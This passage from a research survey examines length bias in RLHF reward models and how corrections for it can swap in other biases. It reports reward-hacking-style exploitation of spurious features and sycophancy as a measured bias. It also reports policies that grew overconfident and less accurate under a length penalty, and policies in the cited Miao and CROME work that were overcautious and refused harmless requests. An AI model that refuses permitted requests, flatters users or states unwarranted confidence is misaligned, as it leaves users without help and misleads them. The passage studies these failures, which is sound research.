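Making scores independent of length removes the length bonus, but it also removes credit for any quality that comes with length. Suppose that each extra 100 tokens of explanation adds 0.2 to a response's quality, and that the reward model adds a length bonus of 0.3. Scores then rise by 0.5 per 100 tokens, and calibration subtracts all of it. A response with 200 extra tokens of useful explanation gains nothing, although it is better by 0.4. A response with 200 tokens of padding scores 0.4 lower than it would without the padding. Calibration should subtract only 0.3 per 100 tokens,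 but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the 0.5 is bias.

For the language-model judges that Hu and colleagues studied, removing the effect of length would likewise remove credit for information. The methods differ in what they remove and in whether they use any evidence about what length is worth:

| Method | What it removes or charges for | Evidence about the value of length |
|---|---|---|
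| Balanced data | Length as a predictor of the label | None |
| ODIN | Correlation between score and length | None |
| Prompt-dependent weight | The same, then restores some for each prompt | Annotators' choices |
| Response-conditioned pairs | Nothing directly | Constructed length instructions |
| Local regression | The average score at each length | None |
| Verbosity direction | What separates verbose from concise rewrites | Rewrites of correct answers |
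| Length penalty, R-DPO | A fixed amount per token | The developer's choice of α |

The rewrites that Fein and colleagues use come closest to separating the length bonus from the value of detail, because the long and short versions are both correct. Open-ended requests, such as those for career advice, have no answer key for judging whether the extra text was worth reading.

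## What policies learn when trained on a length-corrected reward

Developers usually fit a length correction to a fixed set of responses and test it on similar ones. Training then moves the policy towards responses that may be rare in that set. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a reward r is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ).

With β = 0.05, a reward that is higher by 0.5 multiplies a response's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A kind of response that makes up one in 10,000 of the reference model's outputs can therefore make up most of the trained policy's. A length correction that fits typical responses well may be wrong for these rare responses.

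In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen network scored solutions to mathematics problems, and its scores favoured short ones. Training a policy directly on these scores made its solutions 35.2% shorter. With increasingly strong length corrections, length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%, so full correction made solutions longer instead of keeping their length stable. The fully corrected run peaked at 29.2% on the AIME 2026 competition problems, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on true labels, but it ended at 16.2%, below its starting point of 21.2%.

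### Removing one feature from a reward

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analyse what can go wrong. They call the distribution of the fixed responses the audit distribution, and the distribution of the trained policy's responses the policy-induced distribution.

A feature fᵢ is a number measured on a response, such as its length or how confident it sounds. To find how much a reward model depends on each feature, they fit its scores on the audit responses by least squares:

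r(x, y) ≈ g₁f₁(x, y) + … + g_K f_K(x, y).

The coefficient gᵢ is the reward's linear reliance on feature i. Their standard correction subtracts that feature's contribution:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢfᵢ(x, y).

Fitting the corrected scores on the same responses gives a reliance of exactly zero on feature i and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so a check of feature i on those responses will always pass. On other responses, the best-fitting coefficients may differ, so the same subtraction can remove too much or too little. A length penalty also subtracts a multiple of a feature, in this case length, but the developer chooses the coefficient.

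Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the best policies for r and r′. They ask whether average true quality changes, and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changes. A spurious feature carries no information about quality once the prompt and the other features are known.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
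|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

### Why fixed responses cannot settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, substitution and overcorrection can look identical on the audit responses, even to someone who knows the true quality of every response. Their proof uses three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The learned reward is f₁ + f₂ + f₃, but true quality is f₃. In the audit responses, the features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward's reliance on each feature is 1, so correcting for length leaves f₂ + f₃.

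The table compares four reference models, using β = 1. Their responses have the same means and variances, but length may correlate with confidence or quality. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(r / β) shifts each feature's mean by its covariance with r, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −1/β times the correlation between confidence and length, and the same rule holds for quality.

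| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses, their scores and their true quality are the same in every row, so any benchmark computed from them gives the same result for all four policies.

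"Substitution" is a misleading name for the third row, where confidence falls, because the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, even an improvement. For example, a length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic, with quality unchanged, would count as neutral substitution. The theorem doesn't depend on counting improvements, because confidence would rise if it were negatively correlated with length. In either case, the reward's weight on confidence stays at 1, and confidence changes only because it is correlated with length in the reference model's text.

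The proof also relies on audit responses that differ from the reference model's. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that developers who draw the audit responses from the reference model and know β can predict both policies by weighting the responses by exp(r / β) and exp(r′ / β). These predictions become unreliable when training favours responses that the reference model rarely writes.

The theorem also does not establish how often fixed benchmarks are misleading. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise and optimised policies on each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy outcomes of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Benchmark scores are therefore informative about the resulting policies, but two reward models with similar scores can still produce quite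 different policies.

### A length penalty during GRPO training

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork Llama 8B minus λ points per 100 tokens. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value.

Each policy was tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which require a written answer. It also stated how likely each of its TriviaQA answers was to be correct. Calibration error measures the mismatch between this stated confidence and accuracy. The table gives averages over the seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

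| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 (59–62) | 61 (59–63) | 62 (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 (53–58) | 52 (47–57) | 41 (29–52) |
| Mean stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 (78–82) | 82 (80–83) | 84 (82–85) |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 (23–28) | 30 (26–34) | 41 (32–50) |

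With the strongest penalty, responses became shorter and more confident, and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, but MMLU accuracy did not change. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to score confident text higher.

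The gap between average confidence and average accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The hedging argument explains why a policy might sound more certain, but not why it would give more wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the policy declined to answer more often, although they think this unlikely. They also did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change.

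The penalty was also stronger than needed to correct a length bias. Without it, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens. Setting λ to 4 brought the average length slightly below its starting value, with no statistically clear change in accuracy or confidence. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear change to having only four seeds. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made responses 22 tokens shorter than before training. At that setting, a response 50 tokens longer than another must score 4 points higher before the penalty to receive the same reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 98% of annotators would prefer a response with a 4-point lead.

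The experiment is good evidence that pressure for brevity can damage an ability that a multiple-choice test misses, but weaker evidence that removing a length bias causes such damage. It covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the wide interval for TriviaQA at λ = 8 suggests that the seeds differed considerably.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) provides some support from other models. Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty during PPO to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's ratings of the policies still declined late in training, and the policies became overcautious and refused too much. The paper shows this overcaution through examples and does not compare refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

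A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy, because sycophantic responses may be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

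### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two other methods. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the average score at each length, and Fein and colleagues' method removes a verbosity direction from a reward model's internal state. Three of the testers, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, had helped develop the verbosity-direction method. In the tests, five reward models each picked the best of 64 responses by Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to every prompt.

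Calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, but best-of-N depends on the within-prompt correlation. The table shows the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rates against selections by the uncorrected reward model, where 50% is a tie.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, direction removed | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed (%) | Win rate, calibrated (%) |
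|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7 | 48.2 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

After calibration, the within-prompt correlation was larger in magnitude for all four recent reward models except Skywork Llama 8B. On GSM8K, it was larger for all four, but positive. The change of sign probably comes from pooling prompts. Harder mathematics problems tend to produce longer solutions with lower scores, so subtracting the average score at each length favours longer solutions.

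Developers could have found this fault without optimising anything, by computing the within-prompt correlation on the 64 responses before the reward model picked one. They missed it because they measured the wrong statistic on fixed responses, not because a policy had moved to new ones.

A small within-prompt correlation between reward and length did not guarantee better selections. The lowest win rate was 46.2%, for AllenAI's model after its verbosity direction was removed, even though the removal had brought its correlation close to zero. Skywork Qwen 0.6B had the strongest correlation after calibration, yet its win rate rose slightly. Most of these differences are small, and length-controlled win rates still vary somewhat with response length. The largest drop in GSM8K accuracy was 3.6 points, for AllenAI's model after calibration. Because the tests did not measure confidence or sycophancy,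 they cannot show whether another bias replaced the preference for length.

### A survey of 30 corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that no work reports enough to establish success by their criteria. In five works, they found evidence that true quality fell in some setting. Twelve report better policies but do not report how other spurious features changed, and the remaining 13 do not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality.

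The count of five needs careful interpretation because two of the cases come from Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-N tests, and another is a baseline that Bu and colleagues' proposed method outperformed. Bu and colleagues trained Vicuna 7B with PPO on several corrected rewards and used GPT-4o to compare each policy with one trained on the ordinary reward.

| Reward used in PPO | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Mean length (tokens) |
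|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 25 | 45 | 125 |
| ODIN | 28 | 31 | 206 |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 37 | 28 | 228 |

The policy's responses averaged 198 tokens before training and 261 after training with the ordinary reward. Balancing the data made responses much shorter than they were before training and produced the worst ones. The prompt-dependent reward produced the best responses, which were somewhat longer than before training. These results suggest that some extra length was useful, although GPT-4o may also favour longer answers.

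Balancing had mixed effects in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. The resulting policy won 57% of simulated comparisons with ordinary PPO on Stack but only 44% on RLCD. The evidence that R-DPO can do harm is that its win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to 45% at one value of β. Each setting was trained only once, and Park and colleagues did not consider the fall statistically significant, though Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was.

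The standard for success is hard to meet because true quality can't be observed directly and the list of possible spurious features is endless. Lamparth and colleagues accept that researchers can show only that a method avoided substitution among the features they measured. Their rule also counts a change if any one feature exceeds its margin of error, without adjusting for the number of tests. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, a correction that changed none of them would still fail 40% of the time. The survey therefore shows what researchers have left unmeasured, but it doesn't establish how often corrections fail.

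### Policies that improved on several measures

Many of the surveyed corrections improved trained policies. When Huang and colleagues used calibrated rewards to label pairs for DPO, length-controlled win rates rose by about 9.5 points in two Llama 3 8B settings and 7 points in two Gemma 2 9B settings. DPO on uncorrected rewards had lowered performance across eight other benchmarks, and calibration recovered part of that loss. Calibration can therefore help in DPO training even when it fails in best-of-N selection.

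In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026), Zhao, Cai and colleagues fit a curve to the relation between length and reward and train the reward model to be uncorrelated with that curve. The length-controlled win rate rose and responses became shorter in all seven settings they reported, including best-of-N, DPO, SimPO and GRPO. After DPO, scores also rose on MT-Bench and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

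*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026) describes CROME, which trains a reward model on extra pairs built from a language model's account of what makes a response good. A policy trained with it reached a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for the uncorrected reward, and wrote slightly shorter responses. As a side effect, best-of-N selection with the corrected reward picked refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often.

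*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects for several features at once. They train an encoder to represent features such as length, confidence and sycophancy within the reward model's internal state. For each feature, they find the direction in that state that varies with the feature and reduce the output layer's weight along it. They choose the strength of each edit so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs falls by no more than a fixed amount. Given a new dataset, the method ranks the features by their effect on the scores and applies the most relevant edits, without needing preference labels.

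Liu and colleagues used an edited 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model to train two policies, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the latter of which was also used in the GRPO experiment on length penalties. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the trained policies less verbose and less sycophantic than those trained on the original reward, with comparable quality. This is closer to the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for, because it measures a bias other than length in the trained policy. But Claude Sonnet 5 was the only judge, and it did not rate stated confidence. The Mistral reward model also had unusually strong biases to remove. On a test that sets style against human preference, the edits raised its accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1%, while the average gain across five reward models was 18 points.

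Correcting several features together may avoid some of the drawbacks of correcting length alone. Shinoda and colleagues attribute the performance trade-offs of earlier corrections applied after training to their exclusive focus on length.

### Tests to run before and during training

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers test a correction on the responses it leads a policy to produce:

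- Run best-of-N, or a short period of PPO or GRPO, with the original and the corrected reward, and compare the quality of the results using a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria.
- Measure changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, and preferably in formatting and hedging.
- Repeat the comparison with at least two reference models from different families.
- Report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction. If the correction halves the scores, the ranking of responses stays the same, but the KL penalty has twice as much relative weight.
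- If quality falls, try subtracting only a fraction of gᵢfᵢ. If some fraction improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature may have carried real information about quality.

Best-of-N allows most of these comparisons without training a policy, so the main extra work is judging the responses. It is less informative about long training runs, where the policy can move much further from the reference model.

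*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, reaches a similar conclusion from practice. When the team used language models as reward models, offline tests and advance corrections often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning. The team therefore monitored training for responses that grew longer without solving more tasks or reasoning more deeply, and recalibrated the reward model as soon as this happened.
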